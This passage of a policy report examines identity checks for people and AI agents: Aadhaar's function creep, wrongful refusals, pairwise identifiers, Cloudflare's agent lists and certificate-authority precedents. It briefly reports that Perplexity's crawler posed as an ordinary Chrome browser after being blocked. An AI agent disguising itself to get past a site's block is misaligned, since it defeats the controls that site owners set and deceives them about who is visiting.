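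Agents could also make appeals harder to handle. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them. Many of the objections may have been justified. But an office staffed for 1,000 appeals a month that gets 5,000 will either fall behind or start rejecting them without much thought. Services could settle simple cases automatically, such as an expired key that the operator has since replaced, and keep their staff for disputes that need judgement.

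### What signed records can settle

Signed records can shorten an argument about what happened, especially if Asha's operator and the railway each sign their part. They are much less helpful for showing what someone meant or who was at the keyboard.

| Dispute | What a signed record can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the wrong day | The day named in the order | Whether the agent misunderstood Asha or she made a mistake |
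| Asha says she approved nothing | Her account approved the limits at 09:58 | Who was using her account |
| The railway denies refusing the agent | The refusal and its reason, if the railway signed one | Whether an unsigned refusal took place |
| The ticket never arrived | The railway recorded sending it | Whether Asha received it |
| The operator says a thief used its key | That key signed the order | Who had the key |

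Loosemore likewise warns services not to treat a valid session as proof that a person acted. Receipts warrant the same caution, given the false delivery records in Jharkhand.

When a signed record is ambiguous, somebody has to decide who bears the loss. If the railway always treats a valid signature as final, Asha pays whenever her key is stolen or her instruction is misread. The railway could instead refund small disputed amounts and investigate large ones, as long as it watched for customers who disputed every ticket.

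The most useful record for a wrongly refused agent is a signed refusal listing when the railway refused it, which check failed and who can fix it. Asha's operator could compare this with its own log to see whether the fault was an expired key or the railway's outdated copy of the key list. Issuing the record should take little extra work, because the railway's software already identifies which check failed.

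### Measuring redress

A service could publish three numbers: wrongful refusals per thousand users, the share of wrongly refused users it served by override, and the time it took to restore normal access. The first should count people rather than attempts, because an agent with an expired key might retry 500 times in an hour while affecting only one user.

Suppose a benefits website has 200,000 users in a month and refuses 3,000 of them at least once. To estimate how many were wrongly refused, staff investigate a random 300 of the 3,000 and find that 240 had valid claims. Applying that 80% to all 3,000 gives an estimated 2,400 wrongly refused users. Further checks show that 1,800 of them got their benefit the same day through an override. Of the other 600, 540 regained access after four days and 60 after 90 days.

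| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 2,400 ÷ 200,000 | 12 per 1,000 users |
| Served by override | 1,800 ÷ 2,400 | 75% |
| Time to restoration, for those not served by override | 540 people at 4 days, 60 at 90 days | Median 4 days, average 12.6 days |

The website investigated only a sample, so it can only estimate the rate of wrongful refusals, which is probably between 11 and 13 per thousand. The median wait doesn't show that 60 people waited three months, so the website should also publish the share who wait more than 30 days. It also has to count people who are still waiting when it compiles the figures, or the figures will leave out the longest delays.

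The measured length of a failure can depend on when the clock starts and stops. IsDown's *Issue with Bot Management Traffic Categorization For Verified Bots* (2026) describes a fault in June 2026 that made Cloudflare label verified bots as ordinary automated traffic for 1.7 hours. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes another bot detection fault, which began affecting some customers before 1 April. The company closed that incident on 18 May, at least 47 days later, but it had already disabled the faulty rules, so the harm may have ended sooner. For a user, the clock should start at the first wrongful refusal and stop when the normal check works again, even if she files three complaints in between.

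A service could improve its refusal figure by letting everyone in, so it should also publish an estimate of how much fraud gets through, including through overrides. Comparing branches would also help. If one ration shop serves 40% of its customers by override while similar shops nearby serve 5%, it may have a broken scanner, many elderly customers or a dishonest dealer, and an inspector should find out which.

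To count the people who never reach the check, a welfare department would have to call a random sample of everyone entitled to the benefit, including people whose cards it had cancelled. An agent's operator could similarly ask customers about tasks they abandoned, since someone like Asha may give up on the agent without learning that a website refused it.

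## Identifiers reused for new purposes

An identity check can work as designed and still harm people when someone later uses it for another purpose. This is called function creep, and it has happened to Aadhaar in three ways. Governments made a voluntary ID compulsory for more and more services. Phone-shop staff used a check meant for one purpose to justify doing something else. And because so many organisations store the same number, they can combine their separate records about a person.

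### How a voluntary ID became compulsory

UIDAI presented Aadhaar as voluntary when it issued the first numbers in 2010, but government departments soon began asking for it. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for not having an Aadhaar number. In 2015 the court limited Aadhaar's use to a few programmes, including rations and cooking gas, and said it had to stay voluntary in those programmes too.

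The Aadhaar Act of 2016 let governments require an Aadhaar number for subsidies and benefits, and they have since done so for hundreds of schemes. In 2017 the central government told people to link the number to their bank accounts, phone numbers and tax records.

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. Governments could still require Aadhaar for benefits and taxes, but not for bank accounts or SIM cards. The court also objected to section 57, which had let private companies use Aadhaar checks for their own business. It called the section "susceptible to misuse", according to ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025).

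A 2019 amendment loosened these limits by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar checks on customers who agreed to them. On 31 January 2025 the government opened the checks to any private company whose proposal it approves. It did this by amending rules made under the Act, so parliament did not have to pass a new law. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) mentions online shopping, travel, hospitality and health services.

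An ID can also become compulsory in practice while remaining legally voluntary. *DPI*, a critique of India's digital infrastructure by the digital rights group SFLC.in, says this has happened for opening bank accounts and enrolling children in school, despite the court's ruling.

The change can happen in stages, as it did with cooking gas. In October 2023 the petroleum ministry told gas companies to check the biometrics of customers who received subsidies, according to India Education Diary's *MoPNG issues clarification on Biometric Aadhaar Authentication of LPG Consumers*. By 1 December 2025 the companies had checked 71% of customers in the scheme for poor households and 62% of the rest, as IANS's *Number of poor getting subsidised LPG under PMUY scheme touches 10.35 crore* reports.

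In March 2026 the ministry still described its policy as encouragement. News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026) quotes it as saying it had given no fresh direction. Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* argues that official messages had nevertheless left people thinking the check was compulsory for everyone. It also argues that gas distributors were going further than the law.

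Six months later the ministry made the check a condition of the subsidy. Since 1 October 2026, customers who have not completed it can buy gas only at the market price, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). The ministry wants to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using gas meant for households. Customers can do the check when a cylinder is delivered, at a showroom or in a phone app.

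Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains. A household that can't afford gas without the subsidy has little choice but to provide its fingerprints, while a wealthier one can pay the market price instead.

Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports that 89.9% of 274.3 million household customers had completed the check by 19 September, which left about 28 million who had not. That remainder includes duplicate connections and customers who had put off the check, so it is not a count of people wrongly excluded.

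A voluntary check becomes easier to make compulsory as more people complete it, because fewer are left to object. If the total number of customers was about the same in December 2025, making the check compulsory then would have affected roughly 95 million of them, more than three times as many as in September. But the people who still haven't completed the check probably include many who find it hardest, such as those with worn fingerprints.

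### A SIM card and an unrequested bank account

Retail agents for Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, used the fingerprint check for a customer's SIM card to also open an account for her at Airtel Payments Bank, without asking her. The government pays subsidies into whichever bank account is currently linked to a person's Aadhaar number, so her next cooking gas subsidy went into an account she didn't know she had.

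About 1.9 billion rupees in subsidies went into more than three million of these accounts, according to Banerjee, or roughly 600 rupees each. In December 2017 UIDAI suspended the phone company's and the bank's permission to run Aadhaar checks, and regulators later fined the bank, but neither penalty changed the design that had let the subsidies go into these accounts.

Banerjee argues that separate tokens would have prevented it, because a token issued for a SIM card could not have opened a bank account. This is only partly right, because the bank had its own permission to run checks. An agent could have told the customer that her first scan had failed and used a second scan to get a token for the bank. Some ration dealers in Jharkhand did tell customers that successful checks had failed.

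To prevent this, the customer has to see what she is approving through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a text message reading "Open an account at Airtel Payments Bank?" A separate confirmation before the government redirected her subsidy would also have limited the harm, even if the agent had still opened the account.

### One number or three

Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, the dissenter in 2018, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. One of his reasons was that a shared number builds "a bridge across data silos", which lets governments and companies profile people by combining records they hold separately. The majority did not consider this a realistic risk.

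Banerjee thinks events had already proved the majority wrong in January 2018, when journalists paid a small sum for access to a portal that returned the name, address, photograph and phone number belonging to any Aadhaar number. The leak does show that it would be more dangerous for organisations to join their records, because anyone with a list of Aadhaar numbers could have found out whose they were. But it came from one source, so it is not evidence that organisations were joining records.

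Suppose Asha, the woman whose agent buys her train ticket, deals with a bank, a phone company and a clinic. The numbers below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Service | What it knows | With one number | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | She missed two loan payments | 4821 | 7350 |
| Phone company | She moved to Jaipur in May | 4821 | 1946 |
| Clinic | It is treating her for depression | 4821 | 5602 |

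If all three use 4821 and the bank gets the clinic's list, it can match the two lists by number and learn that a customer who missed two payments has depression. It might then refuse her another loan. None of this requires breaking into Aadhaar's database. If each used a different number for her, the bank would search the clinic's list for its own number, 7350, and find nothing.

The three separate numbers are pairwise identifiers. An issuer can produce them with the formula

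identifier = H(k, person, service),

where H is a hash function and k is a secret key that only the issuer knows. The bank gets the same result for Asha each time, so it can recognise her when she returns. The clinic gets an unrelated result, and neither can work out the other's.

The secret key is essential because a 12-digit number has at most 10¹² possible values, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash them all in about 17 minutes. If the hash didn't use a key, the bank could do this once for its own identifiers and once for the clinic's, and recover the Aadhaar number behind both.

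Pairwise identifiers cannot prevent matching on other details. If Asha gives the bank and the clinic the same phone number, they can use it to match her records. A birth date and a postcode may be enough. India has about 19,000 postcodes, so each covers some 74,000 people on average. If their birth dates are spread over 80 years, or about 29,000 days, only two or three people in a postcode share each birth date, and adding sex often narrows the match to one person.

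As more services adopt the same identifier, the possible matches between them also multiply quickly. Three services form three pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Each new compulsory use of Aadhaar therefore makes all the earlier uses a little more revealing.

### Virtual ID and the EU wallet

India introduced Virtual ID in 2018, years after Banerjee and two colleagues proposed something similar under the same name. A Virtual ID is a temporary 16-digit number that people can generate and give out instead of their Aadhaar number. Only one is valid at a time, so Asha might give the same one to her bank and her phone company. If both kept a copy, they could use it to match their records on her.

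UIDAI also began giving each organisation a different token for the same person, which is a true pairwise identifier. But it let some organisations, including banks, keep using the full Aadhaar number. Over a billion people had numbers by then, and neither measure can erase the copies that many of them had already given to employers, phone companies and ration offices.

The European Union is designing its digital identity wallet with this problem in mind. The wallet lets people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving their name. Banerjee describes it as built around unlinkability, which means that two services should not be able to tell they dealt with the same person.

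Leaving out Asha's name doesn't stop two shops from matching her, because an ordinary digital signature is itself a unique string. If she shows both shops the same signed credential, they can match her on the signature. Her wallet can avoid this by storing a batch of credentials and using each one only once, so that the shops have nothing in common to match. An issuer that kept copies could still recognise her credential if a shop passed it on. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent that too, because the shop would never receive the signature.

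The wallet does not help a user much when a service has a legal right to her name. A bank that must identify its customers will get her name and date of birth, and the wallet cannot stop it from matching them with other records.

### What an agent's permissions reveal

An AI agent's permissions can reveal more about its user than a fingerprint check does. When a ration shop checks a customer's fingerprint, it learns that she came and what the device recorded her taking. A delegation credential like the one in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* also contains details about the user and the limits on her agent.

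Asha's agent, for example, may spend up to 1,500 rupees on a ticket. If the railway is given this limit to enforce, it also learns that she is willing to pay 1,500 for a seat that normally costs 900, and it could quote her 1,490. A payment company could enforce the limit instead, so that the railway saw only an approved payment of 900 rupees, but the payment company would learn the limit and where she shops. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the limit.

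In Flanagan's example, a record that someone visited several airlines' websites reveals little. A leak would be worse if it exposed their instruction to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals their health, budget and plans, and no single company needs all of this information.

Even if the agent tells each company only what it needs, a shared identifier could let someone reconstruct the instruction. The airline might receive the medical requirement, and a taxi company the address and time of the interview. A data broker with both records could work out that a particular passenger has a medical condition and is looking for a job. With pairwise identifiers, the broker would have to match the records some other way, such as by arrival time.

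This is a prediction, as nobody seems to have documented companies joining delegation records in this way, and few websites receive such records yet. Signed requests alone don't give websites a personal number to share, because the signature identifies only the operator.

Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents, is working with a company called Fingerprint to identify authorised agents from hundreds of browser, device and network signals. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* presents this as an alternative to blocking every agent. Two websites that collected the same signals might be able to match an agent's visits even if it gave each site a different identifier. But if thousands of customers used identical cloud browsers, the signals would reveal little about any one of them.

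An agent's operator could also reuse a person's authentication for another purpose, as Airtel's staff did. Suppose Asha signs in to the railway so that her agent can buy a ticket, and the operator uses the same permission to download five years of her travel history. The railway could prevent this by giving the agent a token that works only for purchases, rather than letting it use her password. There is no well-documented case of an operator doing this on a large scale.

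Optional agent identifiers could become compulsory too. In August 2026, Cloudflare opened reservations for identity handles and announced plans for wallets from which agents can pay. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* explains that the person holding the main wallet can set an agent's allowance, its largest permitted payment and a list of permitted recipients. These controls are useful, but if shops came to expect a handle from every agent, including those that only compare prices, the handle would become compulsory in practice, as Aadhaar did. This too is still a prediction, and when Cloudflare announced the wallets, nobody could yet spend money from them.

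### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

One identifier has already gained a new use because of agents. Cloudflare introduced the Hashed User ID to help websites detect account fraud by people or bots. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare presented a feature of the same name as a way to stop one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The new purpose is close to the original one and helps honest users, so this is a mild case of function creep. The feature could keep Asha from losing access because a stranger used the same agent service to scrape websites.

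When someone signs in to a website that has turned the feature on, Cloudflare hashes the username into an identifier that stays the same for that account on that website. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* explains that the website's owner can then see the account's network addresses, locations, devices, browsers and recent sign-ins, and can block the account. Asha has no say in whether the website turns the feature on.

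What the code hides depends on who is looking at it.

| Who | What they can learn | Can they match Asha across websites? |
|---|---|---|
| The railway | Her account's activity on its own website | Not with the code, but it has her email address |
| A hotel using the same feature | Her account's activity on the hotel's website | Not with the code, but it may have the same email address |
| Cloudflare | Sign-ins at both websites | Its access to the traffic would make this possible, but it says it does not store the usernames |

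The railway and the hotel get different codes for Asha, so they can't use the codes to match her across their websites. They could still compare email addresses, as they could before the feature existed. The code doesn't make her anonymous to the railway, which already has her username and can receive the code along with her requests.

Cloudflare is in a different position because it handles the traffic of both. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare does not log or store the actual username as part of the service. This is a meaningful protection, but it depends on Cloudflare keeping to it. A zero-knowledge proof would not require the same trust.

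The Hashed User ID also works only for visitors with an account. If an agent reads the railway's timetable without signing in, there is no username to hash. A website that wanted to single out one reader behind a shared agent would need another identifier, or would have to require everyone to sign in to see a timetable that used to be public.

Cloudflare's own reasoning seems inconsistent with that. Rijo quotes a rule from Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that the relationship between users and websites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". If the railway never asked a person for her name when she read the timetable, this rule gives it no reason to demand one from her agent.

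### Tracing harm without a single number

There are good reasons to want an identifier that lasts. An agent may disappear within minutes of doing damage, and the person it harmed may not notice for weeks. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, complains that agents act without a clear, durable or verifiable link to the human who authorised them. For a block to work, a website also has to recognise an abusive user who comes back.

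Neither purpose requires the same number everywhere. A pairwise identifier can last for years at one website, so a shop can use it to block someone who keeps disputing genuine orders. This works only if he can't easily get a new identifier, and the Hashed User ID offers weak protection because he can open another account. The block would be harder to evade if an issuer gave each person only one identifier per shop.

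Tracing harm requires a way to get from the identifier to the person. Asha's wallet could attach her encrypted identity to each purchase, and a body holding the key would decrypt it only when a court or an agreed procedure allowed. The shop could check that the encrypted identity was genuine without being able to read it. Splitting the key between two bodies would prevent either from decrypting her identity alone.

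Pairwise identifiers make abuse spread over many websites harder to catch. Suppose a fraudster falsely disputes one order at each of 200 shops. If the shops all knew the customer by the same number, they would see the pattern as soon as they compared lists. With pairwise identifiers, each shop sees one customer with one dispute, which could be honest.

The shops could instead send the encrypted identity from each disputed order to the body that can open it. That body would see 200 disputes from one person and could cancel his credentials, while the shops would learn nothing about each other's customers. The body would learn nothing about Asha's ordinary purchases, since the shops would report only disputes. This would cause some delay, and an honest customer whose parcels often go missing would need a way to explain.

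A short-lived identifier is enough to detect some kinds of abuse. Cloudflare's *Introducing Ephemeral IDs* gives the example of someone who creates hundreds of fake accounts from one device while changing network addresses. A temporary identifier lets the website notice that the accounts are related, even if the identifier has changed by the time anyone investigates.

Cloudflare argues that some websites only need to know whether a visitor is behaving reasonably, not whether it is human. The company is working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on PACT, a protocol for confirming that traffic is legitimate without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). PACT is still in development, so its effectiveness against determined abusers is not yet known.

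Pairwise identifiers with controlled disclosure therefore seem to answer most of the arguments for a persistent number, at least in theory, but they depend on whoever can open the identities. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises a trilemma described by Cloudflare, in which a system for limiting abuse can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Controlled disclosure keeps accountability and much anonymity by giving up some decentralisation.

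A body set up to reveal identities in serious fraud cases is also open to function creep. It could later be required to reveal them over unpaid fines, much as Indian governments widened the uses of Aadhaar after the Supreme Court had narrowed them. Personhood credentials avoid this risk because even the issuer cannot link a person's pseudonyms, but this also means that a fraud victim could not find out who was behind one.

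## Who controls issuing and checking

Asha would have to trust any body that could reveal the person behind a pairwise identifier, as well as the railway, her agent's operator and whoever issued her credentials. People often object that such systems are centralised, which can refer to four separate powers: issuing credentials, deciding which issuers to accept, performing the check, and hearing complaints. These powers can all belong to one organisation or be divided among as many as four.

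| Power | If its holder makes a mistake | If its holder stops working | If its holder abuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing credentials | Someone gets a wrong birth date, or a thief gets a credential in another person's name | Nobody new can join or renew | Critics or rivals get no credentials |
| Deciding which issuers count | Websites trust a careless issuer or reject a sound one, along with all its customers | Websites rely on an old list | Favoured issuers get in and competitors don't |
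| Performing the check | A rightful user fails or an impostor passes | Nobody passes until it recovers, except through a fallback | It can track people or give false answers |
| Hearing complaints | A wrongful refusal stands | People go without while they wait | It can bury complaints about its own errors |

An outage at a live checking service affects customers within seconds. An issuer's shutdown can take longer to affect them because the credentials it has already signed can keep working until they expire, which leaves some time to find a replacement.

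### UIDAI's combined roles

The Aadhaar Act puts UIDAI in charge of issuing and cancelling numbers, storing the records, responding to checks and setting up the complaints system. UIDAI also licenses the organisations that run checks, which number more than 600 according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK*. Governments, rather than UIDAI, decide where Aadhaar is used, within limits set by the courts. Nobody else issues Aadhaar numbers, so a person whom UIDAI refuses has to rely on a department accepting another document.

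The central database covers 1.44 billion identities. It handles about 100 million checks a day, so an hour's outage would stop roughly four million checks, and more in the daytime.

A ration shop needs other servers as well as UIDAI's. In April 2023 Kerala closed its ration shops for two days while engineers repaired the server their devices relied on. The customers' Aadhaar records were intact, but the shops could not use them. Dividing a system among several organisations doesn't make it more reliable if every purchase needs all of them.

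The best-known leaks also happened outside the central database. In 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, estimated that four government websites had exposed about 130 million Aadhaar numbers. In January 2018 journalists bought a working login to a portal where they could look people up. UIDAI says nobody has broken into the central database, and neither leak contradicts that. But securing the database gives limited protection when hundreds of organisations hold copies of its numbers or can look people up in it.

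The most troubling result of UIDAI's combined roles is that it measures its own mistakes. It creates the record, judges the match and counts the complaints, and no outside body has audited the live system's accuracy. Independent auditors could test the system without access to the database by recruiting 10,000 cardholders at randomly chosen ration shops, confirming their identities from other documents, and counting how many fail the fingerprint check. If 6% failed, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point.

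In September 2026 UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, announced software that lets banks and other partners run Aadhaar face checks on their own servers instead of sending every request to UIDAI. Each bank will have to secure its own process, and a breach at one bank should not reach UIDAI's central systems. Free Press Journal reports that the software should also help Indians abroad, who have often been unable to authenticate because of UIDAI's location restrictions.

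This distributes the work of checking but little of the power over it. An outage at one bank would affect only that bank's customers, which is an improvement. But every bank would run software supplied by UIDAI, so software that matched older faces poorly would do so at every bank. Each bank would also be checking people whose business it wants, which can lead to abuses like Airtel's unrequested accounts. UIDAI should require banks to report their failed checks, or the national figures will become even less informative.

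### Cloudflare's list of agents

Free Press Journal also quotes Mishra as saying that people may delegate authentication to agents. UIDAI would then have to decide which agents to trust, as Cloudflare already does for many websites.

Cloudflare introduced a list of "signed agents" in August 2025. To qualify, an agent had to take directions from an end user, sign its requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first partners were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Cloudflare put its own remote browser in the same category. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into its wider list of verified bots. It now labels each entry "direct" if only the operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if many users can.

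Bot operators generate their own keys, so Cloudflare does not control issuing. For the websites it protects, Cloudflare decides which operators count as verified, performs the check and hears the operators' objections. Website owners can override its decisions, but Cloudflare says it blocks unverified bots by default.

About a quarter of all websites use Cloudflare. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) gives 23.9% for 16 July, and its *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* gives 24.7%. Cloudflare's share of web traffic could be quite different, because these figures count each website once, however much traffic it gets. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching the sites Cloudflare serves is now automated.

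Critics object to one company having this much influence. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, argued that when Cloudflare changes a default, it in effect makes policy for a large part of the internet. They were writing about crawlers that collect training data, a month before the signed-agent list existed, but their argument applies to agents too. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, addresses the list of approved agents directly. Agent Community supports the underlying signature method but objects that Cloudflare both judges agents and controls their access.

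Hogg and Hwang's claim that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots is misleading. They also say that only about 20% of websites use Cloudflare at all. The larger figure is close to W3Techs' 84.4%, which is Cloudflare's share of websites with a known reverse proxy (a service that stands between a website and its visitors). Only about 29% of websites have a reverse proxy that W3Techs can identify. An agent that Cloudflare rejects can therefore still try about three quarters of websites, though it may lose many of the ones its users want.

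There is no good evidence that Cloudflare has used the list against a competitor, and the first group it listed included Browserbase, whose cloud browser competes with its own. Still, a company that judges its rivals alongside its own product should explain its decisions. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that the dashboard does not show why an application failed and tells operators to ask customer support. But the company's August 2026 announcement said that rejections come with a reason, so one of these accounts may be out of date.

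Some planned features would make mistakes harder to notice. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe letting websites randomly block or admit suspected bots, or show them false prices or stock levels. Both options are meant for malicious bots, and website owners would choose whether to use them. But if Cloudflare misjudged Asha's agent, the railway's website might show it a price of 1,600 rupees for a 900-rupee seat. Her agent would report finding nothing within her limit, and she would have no refusal to complain about.

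### Would an open registry help?

Cloudflare has responded to the charge of gatekeeping with a format that lets anyone publish a list of agents. *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes such a list, called a registry, as a text file of web addresses, each leading to an operator's public keys. A university could publish a registry of research agents, or a disability charity could publish one of agents that help blind people. A website can import several registries. An operator can also publish a card giving its name, a contact address and how many requests to expect.

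This would help small websites recognise agents without hiring Cloudflare. It would also help website owners change security companies, since they could take their lists with them. Amazon's agent service plans to give each customer a separate key, so a website could block one customer without blocking the others.

The format helps an agent much less if Cloudflare has left it out. Suppose a charity's registry lists a small agent and Cloudflare's doesn't. About 247 of every 1,000 websites use Cloudflare. If 90% of those keep its default list (an invented figure), the charity's approval makes no difference at 222 of them. If only half keep it, the approval makes no difference at 124. A new file format gives site owners little reason to change the default.

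An open format could even extend Cloudflare's influence. Cloudflare publishes its own registry in the format, and small websites may well choose it because it comes from the biggest company. An agent removed from that registry could then lose access to websites that have never been Cloudflare customers.

It would help more if Cloudflare changed the default, either by asking each new customer to choose among several registries or by accepting any agent listed by an independent registry that meets published standards. In October 2025 Cloudflare said it was working towards using registries in its bot controls and that it expected websites to rely on registries curated by third parties. If it builds such registries into the default settings, much of the critics' case will weaken.

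### How browsers decide which certificates to trust

Web certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, are the closest precedent. Dozens of certificate authorities issue them. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists of trusted authorities, and the browser checks certificates on the visitor's device.

Having many issuers created a weakness because any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public or the browser makers. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates.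 Users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the Google certificate, so their email may have been exposed.

Browser makers began removing DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. DigiNotar had also supplied certificates to the Dutch government, which had to replace them in a hurry. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. Removing the failed issuer protected everyone from further false certificates, but it also harmed legitimate websites that used that issuer.

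Safety improved further once authorities began recording new certificates in public logs, which Chrome has required since 2018. Website owners can search these logs for wrongly issued certificates. Owners of agent lists could likewise publish every addition and removal, with its date and reason, so that outsiders could see whether an owner treated competitors differently.

The threat of removal works less well against a large issuer. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015. After repeated lapses, Google proposed in March 2017 to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, but Chrome did not stop accepting the last of the old ones until October 2018. Removing them all at once would have broken too many websites. Cloudflare would face the same problem if it wanted to delist an agent service with 100 million users.

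Browser makers can also restrain governments. In 2019 Kazakhstan told people to install a state certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers.

The drawback of this protection is that four organisations can decide an issuer's future. An authority rejected by even one major browser is unlikely to survive, because few websites will accept a security warning for all of that browser's users. New authorities also need help to get started. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free certificates, began in 2015 by having an established authority, IdenTrust, vouch for it. It was not on all the major lists itself until 2018. A small agent operator might get started the same way if a larger one would vouch for it.

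### Federated, decentralised and state-run systems

In a federation, several bodies issue credentials and agree on how to recognise each other's. An operator creates a decentralised identifier from its own keys, without applying to anyone. A government would run a state register, as with most national ID systems. The table compares the three arrangements for a hypothetical 100 million agent users.

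| Design | Who can refuse a newcomer | Who loses access if one body fails |
|---|---|---|
| One central list | Whoever runs it | Up to 100 million users |
| Ten issuers of equal size | Each issuer, or whoever decides which issuers count | 10 million, unless they can switch |
| Decentralised identifiers | Nobody can refuse the identifier, but websites can ignore it | The users whose credentials that body signed |
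| State register | The government | Users in that country |

Splitting one issuer into ten makes failures smaller but more frequent. If each issuer has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a single central issuer exposes all 100 million users to that risk. With ten independent issuers, the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.6%, but each failure affects only 10 million users. The average number affected per year is one million either way. The main advantage of having ten issuers is that when one fails, the other nine are still running and can take in its users.

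The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) favours a federated design. A website would choose one or more "trust anchors", bodies whose judgement it accepts, and follow a chain of signed statements from an unfamiliar agent back to one of them. The design can also limit what each issuer may vouch for. Such a limit would have kept DigiNotar from vouching for Google. The foundation maintains OpenID Federation, a standard for this design, so it has an interest in whether the design is adopted.

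The foundation's advice would probably cause some wrongful refusals. It wants websites to refuse an agent whenever they cannot verify the chain, and warns against silently falling back on saved keys. This is a sensible protection against forged credentials, but if a trust anchor goes offline, legitimate agents that depend on it could be refused too. The foundation also expects small organisations to adopt other organisations' trust anchors rather than run their own. If most of them adopt the same two or three, those anchors will have the kind of influence Cloudflare has now.

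Decentralised identifiers protect a newcomer from being refused an identity, but they cannot make a website trust the newcomer. The identifiers cost almost nothing to create, so a blocked fraudster can make another. Websites will therefore want a credential signed by someone they already trust, which gives the signer the power to refuse newcomers.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a framework that combines these identifiers with signed credentials, so that organisations can check each other's agents without prior arrangements. The lowest of its three levels accepts existing sign-in identifiers, which lets companies start quickly but also means they could meet that level without decentralising anything.

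A state register could give operators a legal right to challenge a refusal, which private systems mostly don't offer. Such a challenge can take a long time, though, as Kenya's treatment of citizens in its refugee database shows. The EU is requiring member states to offer identity wallets, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the scheme is aimed at citizens, not agents.

Any of these designs could lead to what South, in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls a "two-tiered web", where identified and trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Cloudflare similarly concedes that its system for passing on trust may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Whether the web splits this way depends mostly on how much websites still let agents do without a recognised credential.

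### The case for central control

The best argument for a central body is that it can stop a dangerous agent quickly. Suppose a thief steals an operator's key and places 100 orders an hour, spread evenly over 1,000 websites. If every website checks each order against one central list, and the list's owner revokes the key within five minutes, about eight orders get through. If each website instead updates its own copy once a day, at different times, about 1,200 get through.

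South makes the same point about delegation. When agents request each new permission from a central server, permissions are easier to revoke, but each request takes longer. When agents can create narrower permissions themselves and pass them on offline, there may be no immediate way to cancel the whole chain of permissions.

Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity's crawler in 2025 shows the value of pooling evidence. According to Rijo, the crawler had posed as an ordinary Chrome browser after being blocked. A single website would have struggled to recognise the disguised crawler, but Cloudflare could compare its behaviour across many sites and act once for all of them.

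But a central body can also spread its own mistakes in five minutes, and fast revocation doesn't require a single issuer. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets organisations tell each other about a revoked credential almost immediately. A website could act on such a warning and still decide for itself when to let the agent back in.

Uniform rules are a more lasting advantage, especially for small operators. If ten registries each required a separate application that took two days, a volunteer project would spend 20 days applying, compared with two days for a common application. If they were willing, the registries could agree on a common form and still make separate decisions.

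The argument that one body is easier to hold accountable is weaker. UIDAI is a single body with a statutory duty to handle complaints, yet people went without rations while UIDAI and the departments referred them to each other. Accountability requires somebody who can overrule the decision. Cloudflare's customers can at least threaten to leave, but Asha isn't a customer and doesn't have that option.

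The power to decide complaints is therefore the one most worth separating from the others. An independent panel could order a list's owner to restore a wrongly removed agent within, say, three days, while the owner could still remove agents immediately. This would keep most of the speed of central control and limit how long a mistake lasted.

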